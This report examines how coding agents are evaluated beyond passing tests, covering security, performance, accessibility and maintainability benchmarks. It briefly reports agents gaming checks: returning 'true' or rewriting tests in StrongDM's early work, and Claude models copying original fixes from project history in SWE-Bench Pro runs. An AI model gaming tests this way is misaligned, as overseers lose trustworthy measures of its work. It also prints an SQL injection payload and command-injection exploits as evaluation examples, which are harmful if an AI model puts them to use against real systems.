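# Evaluating coding agents on quality attributes that no test checks

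## What tests check and what they leave out

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code in a repository over many steps to finish a task, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. Researchers compare agents mostly by running a project's tests on the code they write and counting how often it passes, and AI companies often use such test results to train their models. Tests are good at showing whether code does what the task asked, which is called functional correctness. They seldom show whether the code is secure, fast, usable by people with disabilities or easy for the next developer to change. These other properties are called quality attributes. Researchers disagree about how to measure them in agents' code and how well agents do on them.

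### How a coding agent gets its score

The usual design comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which draws its tasks from the history of open-source projects. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a user reports a bug or requests a feature in an "issue", and a contributor answers with a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review before merging it. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that also edited the project's test files. After trial runs of the tests, 2,294 tasks remained.

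For each task the agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the human fix, and, as Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, explain, nothing else. The tests stay hidden. The agent returns a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. A scoring program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the human contributor's fix. They show whether the agent solved the issue.
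- Pass-to-pass tests passed before the fix and must go on passing. They show whether the agent broke something that used to work.

A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. The resolve rate is the share of tasks the agent resolves. There is no partial credit for a near miss or extra credit for a well-made solution.

In 60% of tasks, exactly one test changes from fail to pass. The average is 9.1 fail-to-pass tests per task, but a few tasks with hundreds of them raise that figure. The median task also has 51 tests that check existing behaviour, in codebases that average 438,000 lines. Those tests come only from the files that the original pull request edited, so a patch can pass them all and still break something elsewhere in the project.

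Agents also vary from run to run: the same model may solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. The standard way of handling this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the formula that most researchers now use. They draw n attempts at a problem, count the number c that pass, and compute

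pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all failures. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

Suppose an agent makes 10 attempts and 3 pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30, and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The simpler formula for pass@5, 1 − (1 − 0.30)⁵, gives only 0.83, and Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased.

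The jump from 0.30 to 0.92 assumes that someone can pick out an attempt that works. Chen and colleagues compare pass@k to a choice by an oracle that already knows the tests. The oracle does not distinguish among attempts that pass, so if one of the three successful attempts leaves a security hole and another does not, pass@k counts them the same.

### Four quality attributes

Software engineers have a standard vocabulary for qualities other than correctness. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024), an identical edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 25010:2023, divides software product quality into nine characteristics. One of them, functional suitability, includes functional correctness. The other eight include security, maintainability and performance efficiency.

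The standard defines security as a product's capability to give people and other programs only the access they are authorised to have, and to defend itself against attack. Researchers usually classify security flaws by the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of flaw types. The standard defines maintainability as the capability to be modified "by the intended maintainers with effectiveness and efficiency". Maintainability includes modularity (changing one part doesn't affect the others) and reusability (the same code can be used in several places).

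Performance efficiency, or performance for short, means doing the job within a specified time and at a specified throughput, without wasting memory, processor time or other resources. Most issues specify no time limit, so researchers tend to compare the running time and memory use of generated code with those of a reference solution. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of ways to improve the quality of AI-written code, adopts this measure.

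ISO/IEC 25010 is less helpful for accessibility. The 2011 edition listed it by name, but the 2023 edition split it into "inclusivity" and "user assistance", and inclusivity is broad enough to cover differences in education and economic situation. For web developers, the World Wide Web Consortium's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are more concrete. Under WCAG, a web page is accessible if it meets the success criteria, one of which requires every form field to have a name that assistive software can read.

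Research has not covered the four attributes equally. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 109 papers on the quality of generated code beyond correctness. Security accounted for 33.6% of them, performance for 23.3% and maintainability for 17.2%, with readability counted separately at 12.9%. Accessibility had no category of its own. Practitioners in two workshops held by Sun and colleagues instead put maintainability and readability first, and warned that generated code may accumulate technical debt, the future work that today's shortcuts create. Part of the reason for this difference may be that trying an exploit or timing a program gives a clearer result than judging how easy code will be to change next year.

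### Requirements that nobody states

Under ISO/IEC 25010, a product's functions should meet "stated and implied needs", but issues mostly cover the stated ones. An unstated requirement is one that a competent developer would respect although neither the task nor its tests mention it. Some are general, such as not letting strangers read the password table. Others are specific to one project and are implicit in its code or known to its developers. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents*, count such unwritten team conventions among the main obstacles to using agents on real codebases.

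The word "competent" in that definition separates an unstated requirement from an unfair one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions and a correct solution doesn't need. A developer could fail this test without having overlooked anything. OpenAI's later audit of another benchmark, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, treats a requirement as fair if nearby code and conventions in the repository settle the ambiguity, and the task as underspecified if nothing does. Applying such rules still takes judgement. OpenAI's pipeline marked 200 of the audit's 731 tasks as broken for this and other faults, while experienced engineers marked 249.

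Quality attributes and unstated requirements overlap but are not the same. An issue can require a page to load within 200 milliseconds, which makes speed a stated requirement that a test can check. An unstated requirement can also be functional, as in the example below.

### A search page that passes every test

Imagine a club with a small website written in Python. An issue asks for a public page on which visitors can search the member directory by name. The page should list each match with the member's branch and joining date, or show "No members found". A coding agent submits this function:

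```python
@app.route("/members/search")
def search_members():
    q = request.args.get("q", "")
    rows = db.execute(
        "SELECT name, branch_id, joined FROM members "
        "WHERE name LIKE '%" + q + "%'"
    ).fetchall()
    results = []
    for row in rows:
        branch = db.execute(
            "SELECT city FROM branches WHERE id = ?", (row["branch_id"],)
        ).fetchone()
        results.append((row["name"], branch["city"], nice_date(row["joined"])))
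    return render_template("search.html", results=results)
```

The page's template contains this form:

```html
<form>
  <input type="text" name="q">
  <button>Search</button>
</form>
```

The agent also wrote `nice_date`, a helper that turns 2024-03-09 into "9 March 2024". The project already has a function that does this, `format_date`, in another file.

The two fail-to-pass tests run against a test database of three members. One searches for "Okafor" and checks that the page contains "Ada Okafor", "Leeds" and "9 March 2024". The other searches for "zzz" and checks for "No members found". The pass-to-pass tests cover logging in, paying fees and `format_date`. All the tests pass, so the task counts as resolved, but the page has a flaw in each of the four attributes.

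The function is insecure because it pastes whatever the visitor types straight into a database command. If a visitor types `x' UNION SELECT password_hash, 1, '2024-01-01' FROM users --`, the quotation mark after the `x` ends the search term, and the database runs the rest as part of the command. The page then lists the users' password hashes where the names should be. This is SQL injection, number 89 in the CWE catalogue. A placeholder would prevent it by keeping the input separate from the command, and the agent used one a few lines further down. No test fails, because neither "Okafor" nor "zzz" contains a quotation mark. A test that happened to search for "O'Brien" would have exposed the flaw by crashing the page.

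The performance flaw is in the loop, which sends another query for each member found. The test database has three members, so a search sends at most four queries and finishes in a few milliseconds. In a directory of 20,000 people, a search for the letter "a" might match 15,000 and send 15,001 queries. At one millisecond each, the visitor would wait fifteen seconds for data that a single combined query could fetch. The tests don't count queries or set a time limit, and a time limit would hardly help with only three members.

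The search box has no label. A sighted visitor can guess its purpose from the button beside it, but a blind visitor's screen reader may announce a text field without any hint of what to type. The tests check the page's text for certain words and don't check the form.

The duplicate date function is a maintainability flaw. Unlike the others, it can't be detected by a test that only runs the page and checks its output, because `nice_date` and `format_date` return the same result for every date. It causes trouble later, when the club changes its date format and a developer edits `format_date`, but the search page still shows the old style. If anything, the scoring favours the duplicate, because changing a shared function to suit a new page risks breaking a pass-to-pass test, while writing a separate function does not.

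A developer could have written tests for the first three flaws: one that enters a malicious search term, one that counts the queries, and one that checks for the label. Contributors rarely write such tests. As OpenAI points out, the tests in a pull request exist to validate one specific change. The search page is made up, but the pattern is common enough in practice. Kadam ran current frontier agents on repository tasks that come with security tests, and the agents wrote working but insecure code on about four tasks in ten.

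### When nearly every model passes

None of this was urgent while agents could hardly produce working code. In 2023 the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reported that the top agent had reached 20% by August 2024. It also launched a cleaner subset of 500 tasks vetted by software engineers, which became the standard benchmark. The top score on that subset was 80.9% in February 2026. On September 1, 2026, the leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 97.00%, or 485 of the 500 tasks. The top seven models were within two percentage points, or ten tasks, of one another. Vals AI, which tests models independently, has since stopped running the benchmark on new releases because scores have saturated.

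OpenAI had already stopped reporting it on February 23, 2026, for other reasons. Its engineers audited 138 tasks that one of its models had failed to solve consistently, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. In June 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated a much lower error rate of 5 to 10% for the whole set. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the human fixes or task descriptions from memory, which suggests that the training data had included them.

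Given these figures, a score of 97% is odd. The audit implies that about 82 tasks are flawed, and OpenAI called such tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. A model that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. To reach 97%, Claude Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have remembered the original fixes, it may have become very good at guessing what a project's maintainers would do, and the audit may have been too harsh. The score still fits the view that current models can fix small, clearly described bugs in well-known Python projects, but it is now of little use for ranking them.

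Harder tests would make it possible to rank models again for a while. OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Frontier models' scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Even a benchmark with difficult tasks, flawless tests and no leaks would just measure functional correctness better, and the club's search page would still get full marks. Kadam draws the same conclusion from saturation, because once nearly every model passes, nobody can use the tests to tell which code is better.

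Researchers disagree about what should supplement tests. Some would add nothing, because they think good tests and better models are enough, and that models that become reliable at writing correct code will also learn to write it well. Others hold that every attribute can have an executable check, one that runs the program, such as an attack on the search page or a count of its queries. A third group favors static analysis, in which a program inspects code without running it, as the practical yardstick because it takes few resources and works on almost any project. A fourth relies on a reviewer's judgement and asks whether an experienced maintainer, or a language model acting as a judge, would accept the change. Still others argue that quality shows only in later work on the code, so they would grade the search page by asking for the next feature and seeing how much trouble the old code causes.

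## The view that good tests and better models are enough

Some engineers see no need to measure code quality separately. They would improve the tests, wait for better models and judge a program only by what it does. A few companies already work this way and ship agent-written code that no person has read.

### Shipping code that nobody reads

StrongDM sells software for controlling who can use a company's systems. In July 2025 its co-founder Justin McCarthy and two colleagues formed a team to see how far they could get without writing any code by hand. McCarthy's *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026) includes the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

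At first the agents took shortcuts. Writing `return true` will pass a narrowly written test, and an agent that can edit the tests can rewrite them to match its code. The team responded by writing "scenarios", which it often keeps outside the codebase. Each scenario describes something a user wants to get done, from start to finish, and a language model judges each attempt. The team reports "satisfaction", the fraction of attempts that would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, it built imitations of six outside services, including Slack and Jira. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, the agents keep revising until the scenarios pass and stay passing.

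StrongDM's *Techniques* compares the resulting code to a trained neural network's "opaque weights whose correctness is inferred exclusively from externally observable behavior". Engineers decide whether a network works by trying it on data they kept out of its training, rather than by reading its weights, and the scenarios are meant to serve the same purpose as that data.

The programmer Simon Willison visited the team in October 2025, when it already had working demonstrations, and described the visit in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking at the code* (2026). He was impressed, but called security software the last thing he would expect people to build from unreviewed code. He also worried about the price, because McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on model use. McCarthy's account shows that a team can work this way, but it includes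 no defect rates, so readers can't judge how reliable the software is.

### The case for judging by behaviour

People who use the club's search page never see its source code. They would have no complaints if the page gave the right answers quickly, worked with a screen reader and kept the password table private. The main remaining reason to care about the code itself would be that someone has to change it later, and some engineers argue that agents have made this easy.

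Chad Fowler, a venture investor and former chief technology officer of the to-do app Wunderlist, argues in *Evaluations Are the Real Codebase* (2025) that code is no longer the asset worth protecting, because regenerating a service is often faster than understanding and modifying it. "If deleting your codebase feels terrifying, your evaluations are insufficient," he writes. In *Regenerative Software*, he proposes having agents produce competing implementations and choosing between them based on their evaluation results.

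Steve Yegge, who builds a tool for running many agents at once, expects software to last less than a year before someone replaces it (*Six New Tips for Better Coding with Agents*, 2025). He went further in an interview that the publisher O'Reilly wrote up as *Steve Yegge Wants You to Stop Looking at Your Code*, saying, "Code is a liquid. You spray it through hoses."

A less drastic option is to keep the code and have an agent clean it up when it causes trouble. If the club's two date functions ever diverge, an agent can merge them. Better models may also leave less to clean up. Willison quotes an argument that competition will push AI companies towards models that write good code, because good code is cheaper to generate and maintain. Kadam found that more capable models write more secure and maintainable code, though not more efficient code.

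Much of what looks like low quality may also be a functional fault that the tests missed. The search page's security hole, for example, makes it crash on "O'Brien". Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) offer some evidence for this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They took solutions to short Python exercises that had passed the original tests and ran them against a much larger hidden set. Of ten sampled solutions that failed the larger set, most had logical errors or mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, but some were too slow. Solutions that failed the larger set also broke naming and formatting rules more often than those that passed it. Stricter tests would therefore have made the accepted code more readable on average, even though they don't check readability.

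The argument doesn't cover code that works but is badly designed. In *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, Doernenburg (2026) describes adding a feature to a Mac application that shows the status of software builds. Some requests need an access token and others don't, so the existing code marked the token as optional. The agent's new functions required one. When this caused an error, the agent passed an empty string wherever there was no token. The program ran, but it now had two ways to represent a missing token, and every call to those functions needed the workaround. The proper fix was to make the token optional in the new functions too, by adding a question mark to each declaration.

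An agent could have made that fix in seconds, but only after Doernenburg had noticed the problem. Cleaning up on demand is difficult for a team that never reads its code, because the team learns that the code needs cleaning up only when changes start to take longer or break things. Doernenburg used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may make this mistake less often.

### What audits of the tests found

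Tests can be enough only if they are good, and the tests in the main benchmarks often aren't. OpenAI found that 35.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited had tests that required one particular implementation, and another 18.8% had tests for things the issue didn't mention. For example, one pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs in the same function, but the task described only one of them. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

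These faults make agents look worse than they are, which supports the view. But OpenAI had picked tasks that its o3 model often failed, and that selection tends to find tests that reject good code but miss tests that accept bad code.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro looked for tests that let incomplete solutions through. Its agent-assisted review found this fault in 4.1% of tasks, while engineers named it as the main problem in 9.4%. No other category showed such a large disagreement. Agents may be worse than people at noticing what a test leaves out, which matters if agents are to write the tests as well as the code. The true share of tasks with this fault could be even higher, because the reviewers examined only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged.

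Datacurve, a startup, wrote tests from scratch for DeepSWE, a benchmark released in May 2026 with 113 new tasks in 91 open-source projects. Epoch AI explains that each task has a hand-written verifier, a program that checks how the code behaves and accepts any implementation with the correct behavior.

To compare these verifiers with SWE-Bench Pro's inherited tests, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on each task. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports how often the judge disagreed with the verdict:

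| | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong patch | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Rejected a correct patch | 24% | 1.1% |
| Total disagreement | about 32% | 1.4% |

The percentages appear to be shares of all runs. If half the SWE-Bench Pro runs passed, about one accepted patch in six was wrong.

Datacurve ran this comparison on its own product, and language models are unreliable judges. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that such judges accepted many patches that had failed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. On the same tasks, they accepted failed patches from the stronger half of agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Some of those patches may have been correct, since many of the tests are flawed. An outside review, *Auditing DeepSWE*, reports that 4 of DeepSWE's 113 reference solutions fail their own verifiers.

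Even so, judge error probably can't explain a gap as large as 32% versus 1.4%. Datacurve used a judge on both benchmarks, and a lenient judge would have had many failed patches to wrongly accept on DeepSWE, where models score lower. Careful engineers can evidently write much better tests than the tests that benchmarks take from pull requests.

Tests of behaviour can't detect an agent that cheats by copying the original fix, because the copied code works. Datacurve found that two Claude models had looked up the original fix in the project's history in more than 12% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs it reviewed. DeepSWE removes the later history so that agents can't look up the fix there.

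### Why more attempts do not help

The main objection to relying on tests is that they accept some bad solutions, and trying again doesn't remove them. Stroebl and colleagues worked this out for functional correctness, but the same mathematics applies to any attribute.

Suppose a share p of an agent's solutions is good. The tests accept all the good solutions and a share f of the bad ones. Then the share of bad solutions among those accepted is

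f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

If 30% of solutions are good (p = 0.3) and the tests accept 20% of the bad ones (f = 0.2), then out of 100 solutions, the tests accept all 30 good ones and 14 of the 70 bad ones. So 14 of the 44 accepted solutions, or 32%, are bad.

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. An agent that keeps trying until a solution passes the tests will get a pass within ten attempts 99.7% of the time, but 32% of what it submits will still be bad. An oracle that could recognise good solutions would find one within ten attempts 97% of the time.

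Tests that are too strict make this worse. If they also reject 30% of the good solutions, only 21 good ones pass alongside the 14 bad ones, and the share of passing solutions that are bad rises to 40%.

The formula also shows what better tests (a lower f) and better models (a higher p) can achieve. The table gives the share of accepted solutions that are bad. In the first column, f is 1, meaning the tests don't check the attribute at all.

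| Share of good solutions | f = 1 | f = 0.2 | f = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3 | 70% | 32% | 4.5% |
| p = 0.6 | 40% | 12% | 1.3% |
| p = 0.9 | 10% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

In practice p varies from task to task, which makes extra attempts harmful. Stroebl and colleagues measured this variation for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Its solutions were correct 87% of the time on the easier 58% of exercises and 13% of the time on the rest. The tests accepted a quarter of the wrong solutions. With these values, the formula gives a bad share of about 4% on the easy exercises and 63% on the hard ones. Most easy exercises get an accepted solution on the first attempt, so further attempts mainly add wrong solutions to hard exercises. The overall bad share rises from 16% after one attempt to 28% after unlimited attempts.

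Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong solution does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. For the four models they compared, the answer was five or fewer, even if computing is free.

Those models are long obsolete, but the problem remains. In Kadam's 2026 experiments, the more solutions two Gemma models generated for a ranking rule to choose from, the worse the chosen solution did on hidden tests. StrongDM's loop has the same weakness. Data kept out of a model's training is a fair test because engineers don't keep retraining the model until it passes. StrongDM's agents, however, keep revising their code until it passes the scenarios, so the code may work for those scenarios and little else.

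### How far better tests can go

People who hold this view can reply that engineers can lower f, and DeepSWE suggests that they can lower it a long way for functional correctness. Replacing an old business system is an especially favourable case. Mechanical Orchard, which sells such replacements, points out in *The Software Dark Factory* that the old system already supplies the right answers, so engineers can compare the new one against it.

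Formal proof could go further than tests. A proof checker never accepts a false proof, so the remaining risk is that the specification leaves something out. *SWE-Proof* (2026) applies machine-checked proofs to real issues and includes an adversarial audit of the specifications.

All this takes work. *SWE-bench* collected thousands of tasks by reusing existing tests, whereas DeepSWE has 113. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 tasks, which are large projects such as reproducing a whole library and are designed to make cheating difficult.

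How far f can fall for the other attributes depends on whether a fault shows up in the program's behaviour:

- **Performance.** A large enough test, such as a search of a full-sized member directory, would expose the search page's slow loop. The larger test set that Stroebl and colleagues used already had a time limit, though a loose one: a solution could take one second or four times as long as the reference, whichever was greater.
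- **Accessibility.** A scenario in which the visitor relies on a screen reader could reveal the unlabelled search box, but someone has to think of writing it.
- **Security.** Attackers do things that appear in no ordinary user's story. A team can replay known attacks, and for SQL injection that might bring f close to zero. For a flaw that nobody has thought of, f stays close to 1.
- **Maintainability.** For code like the club's duplicate date function, which behaves just like the original, f is 1, however good the tests of behaviour are.

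For maintainability, then, the view depends on rewriting taking little effort. Generating the code may take little effort, but checking it does not. As the software developer Ayende argues in *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, existing code has held up under review, users and production, while its replacement has not yet been through them. Every rewrite is also another chance for a bad version to pass the tests. If 4.5% of accepted versions are bad, the chance that at least one of ten rewrites is bad is about 37%.

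In *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects*, Ayende is happy to regenerate a one-off program but thinks architecture matters more than ever in an application that has to last a decade. The case for ignoring the code is therefore strongest for small, short-lived programs and for replacements that engineers can check against a working original.

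## The view that every attribute can have an executable check

Some researchers agree that the way to judge code is to run it, but they don't expect ordinary tests to cover every quality attribute. They would write a separate check for each one. For example, they check security by attacking the program, and speed by giving it a heavy workload and measuring its performance. These checks produce observable results, such as a stolen password or a count of processor instructions, so nobody has to guess from the source code how the program will behave. Researchers have developed this approach furthest for security and performance.

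### The case against guessing from the source

Before 2025, researchers mostly relied on static analysis to score the security of generated code. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) shows how static analysis can misjudge code, using the example of a web page that redirects visitors to an address they supply. The page should first check that the address belongs to a trusted site. Checking only that the trusted name appears somewhere in the address is not enough, because an attacker can put that name at the end of a hostile address. CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, has a rule that detects this mistake by searching for certain Python operations, such as `in` and `endswith`. The rule caught two insecure versions of the code, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a version that was safe.

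*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) adds practical objections to static analysers. An analyser has to support each programming language and framework separately, and it may miss whole classes of flaws. Many are paid services, which makes scores hard for other researchers to reproduce.

Testing a program by attacking it avoids these problems because the same attack can be run however the code is written. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) reuses the tasks from *CWEval* because a program fails their security tests only if it misbehaves under attack, no matter how suspicious its code looks.

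Vero and colleagues concede that static analysis can cover every path through a program, while an attack follows only a few. They argue, however, that their attacks come from the application's specification and therefore target what a real attacker would try.

### A BaxBench task from specification to score

BaxBench tests whether a model can write a backend, the part of a web application that runs on a server and answers requests. Vero and colleagues devised 28 scenarios, such as a login page and a shopping cart, and combined each with 14 web frameworks, which gives 392 tasks. The simplest scenario is a calculator:

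1. **Specification.** The model receives a description in OpenAPI, a standard format for listing the requests a program accepts and the replies it should give. The calculator must accept text such as "1 + 2*3" and return "7", or return an error if the input is invalid. The description doesn't mention security.
2. **Functional tests.** The scoring program starts the model's code in an isolated container and sends it valid and invalid requests. The tests use only the web interface, so the same tests work for all 14 frameworks.
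3. **Exploit.** The scoring program then sends commands in place of arithmetic. One asks the operating system for the name of the current user, and another creates a file called `danger.txt`. If the reply contains "root", or if the file turns up in the container, the calculator has run an attacker's command.
4. **Joint score.** The solution counts only if it passes every functional test and every exploit fails.

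One of the models, Qwen2.5 72B, solved the calculator task with Python's `eval`, which runs any text as code. This one-line solution gets the arithmetic right but also runs an attacker's commands. When the prompt named the dangers to avoid, the model wrote a longer program that accepts only numbers and arithmetic operators. Across all models and tasks, secure solutions were on average 5.9% longer than exploitable ones, and for the calculator they were 15.1% longer.

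Security experts wrote the exploits by hand. They started from a list of likely flaws and extended it by studying sample solutions from GPT-4o and human programmers. They also ran a static analyser on these samples, but only to get ideas for attacks. Some of the checks examine what the application leaves behind, and one of these searches the database for passwords stored unprotected.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 wrote the most working programs, passing the functional tests on 60% of tasks. o3-mini had the best joint score, 35%. Exploits succeeded on about half of the working programs. Those models are obsolete, and Kadam found that more capable models write more secure code.

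### Why a secure program must also work

Peng and colleagues point out that a program that does nothing would get full marks on a benchmark that scores only security. A calculator that answers every request with an error, for example, would resist every exploit.

Something similar happened with SafeCoder, a method other researchers had used to train CodeLlama-7B, a small model, to write more secure code. They measured security and functional correctness on separate sets of tasks, and the model seemed to have become more secure with no loss of correctness. Peng and colleagues then tested it on CWEval, whose tasks check both properties at once. The share of its solutions that worked had fallen from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share that were both working and secure had fallen from 13.8% to 7.4%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive operations, such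 as opening files, which the CWEval tasks require but the algorithm puzzles in most functional benchmarks do not.

CWEval has 119 tasks in five programming languages. For each one, Peng and colleagues wrote a secure solution and an insecure solution that also works, to show that the flaw is real and avoidable. Their security tests check more than the program's output. Some set a time limit, to catch code that an attacker could stall with a difficult input, and others detect illegal memory access.

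The score, func-sec@k, uses the pass@k formula but counts an attempt as a success only if it is functionally correct and secure. The earlier agent passed on 3 of its 10 attempts. If only one of those 3 is secure, pass@1 is 0.30 but func-sec@1 is 0.10, and pass@5 is 0.92 but func-sec@5 is 0.50. In the original experiments, GPT-4o scored 80.8% for working code on a single attempt and 50.2% for code that was also secure.

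The share of working solutions that are secure can mislead. For the SafeCoder model, it rose from 45% to 48% while the number of usable solutions halved. It also compares models on different tasks, because each model solves a different set.

### Security tests from real projects

The BaxBench and CWEval tasks start from nothing or from a short description, whereas coding agents mostly work on existing projects. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes from the history of such projects. ("Vibe coding" means letting an agent write software and hardly reviewing the result.)

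They began with more than 20,000 commits in which developers had fixed a security flaw, and kept those from Python projects where the fix also changed the tests. For each fix, they went back to the version just before it, when the affected feature worked but was insecure, and had an agent delete the feature's code. The task is to write the feature again from a description that doesn't mention the flaw. The project's existing tests check that the feature works, and the tests that came with the fix check that it is secure.

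A task was valid only if three versions of the project behaved as expected:

| Version of the project | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | fail | fail |
| Old, insecure feature | pass | fail |
| Fixed feature | pass | pass |

This left 186 tasks covering 79 types of flaw, in codebases that average 236,000 lines. The open-source framework SWE-agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code most often. Its code worked on 106 tasks (57.0%) but was also secure on only 22 (11.8%). About four in five of its working solutions therefore had a security flaw, even though the prompt included a general reminder about security.

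One of these flaws was in Django, a web framework. The agent had to write the function that checks passwords at login. For an account with no usable password, its version returned "no" immediately, whereas the secure version first runs a fake check that takes as long as a real one. The function still returned the correct result, so the functional tests passed, but an attacker who times the replies can work out which usernames exist.

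These are tasks that human developers once got wrong, so the results show how agents do where a competent person is likely to make mistakes, not how often they write insecure code in ordinary work.

Newer agents do better. Endor Labs, which sells code security tools, runs an extended version of SusVibes on new models. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* lists 21 combinations of agent and model tested up to May 2026, and the highest joint score is 24.0%. In September, Haynes (2026) reported in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote working code on 87.2% of tasks and working, secure code on 37.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.1% and 34.1%. Compagna (2026), also at Endor Labs, gives Fable 5.1 a joint score of 36.9%, which is one task fewer.

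Of Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions, 67 were secure. Haynes compares merging such code because it passed the tests to flipping a coin. The comparison holds for the kind of task SusVibes selects, but a typical change to a program carries less risk. Endor Labs also has a commercial interest in showing that agents write insecure code. When it tested SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, it got a functional score of 55.3%, close to that of Zhao and colleagues, and a joint score of 7.8%, four points lower than theirs.

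The problem extends beyond Python and one company's tests. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) has 450 tasks in seven languages, with separate functional and security tests. The six frontier agents tested usually wrote code that worked, but the code was rarely secure.

In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) test agents on memory errors in C and C++, such as writing past the end of a buffer. They object that SusVibes uses the version just before the fix, although the flaw may have entered the project much earlier. They instead find the commit that introduced each flaw and give the agent the task the human developer was doing at the time. The scoring program then runs the functional tests and an input known to trigger the original flaw. It also runs a static analyser to look for new flaws, because an attack on the old flaw can't reveal them. Any solution with a new warning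 counts as "suspicious" and doesn't score, although the warning may be a false alarm. Of the agents from 2025 that they tested, the best scored 23.8% on the 105 tasks.

### Counting instructions instead of seconds

Performance is hard to check because the same program's running time varies from run to run. Other programs compete for the processor and memory, and data that was in fast memory on one run may not be there on the next.

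EvalPerf, a 2024 benchmark, deals with variation in running time by counting the instructions the processor executes. A program given the same input twice executes almost the same number of instructions, whatever else the machine is doing. Suppose running time varies by 12% between runs and the instruction count by 0.03%. If a patch removes 5% of a program's work, a single timing can't show the improvement, but the instruction count changes by more than 150 times its variation between runs.

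The choice of input matters as much as the choice of measure. Small inputs hide slow code, as the club's three-member test database did, so EvalPerf uses inputs that require a lot of computation.

An instruction count doesn't capture time spent waiting. A program that waits ten seconds for a disk or another computer executes few instructions in that time, but its user still has to wait. When Kadam tested techniques for making generated code more efficient, the running time fell without a drop in the instruction count in about half the cases. Some of those gains may be noise, and others may be real savings that the count doesn't capture.

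### Speeding up whole projects

Three newer benchmarks, GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, measure running time on real projects. The agent has to make part of a project faster, and the scoring program compares the result with the original code and with a reference patch, the change that human developers made to speed up the same code. As with security, the agent's code must still work, because an agent could otherwise make it faster by removing necessary steps.

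Each benchmark has a rule that a reference patch must satisfy before the task is valid:

- **GSO** uses performance tests generated for the purpose. The patch must generally make each test run at least 1.2 times as fast.
- **SWE-Perf** uses the project's own unit tests. After 20 repetitions, the statistics must support a gain of more than 5%.
- **SWE-fficiency** uses scripts that put the slow code to work. The time saved must be more than twice the standard deviation of the patched code's running times.

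Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, tried to reproduce these speedups. They ran all 740 reference patches on four types of Google Cloud machine, three times on each, and counted the patches that succeeded in all twelve runs:

| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Faster than the original code every time | 91 | 48 | 470 |
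| Met the benchmark's own rule every time | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in running time | −54.2% | −0.03% | −56.0% |

SWE-Perf did badly because its median reference patch hardly changed the running time, even though its timings varied less than those of the other two benchmarks. Most unit tests do too little work to make slow code noticeable.

More of GSO's tasks are useful than the 39 counted as valid. Most of its reference patches sped up the code in every run, but many missed the required speedup in at least one of twelve runs, which was enough to disqualify the task. A task whose reference patch narrowly misses the threshold can still show a large difference between two agents.

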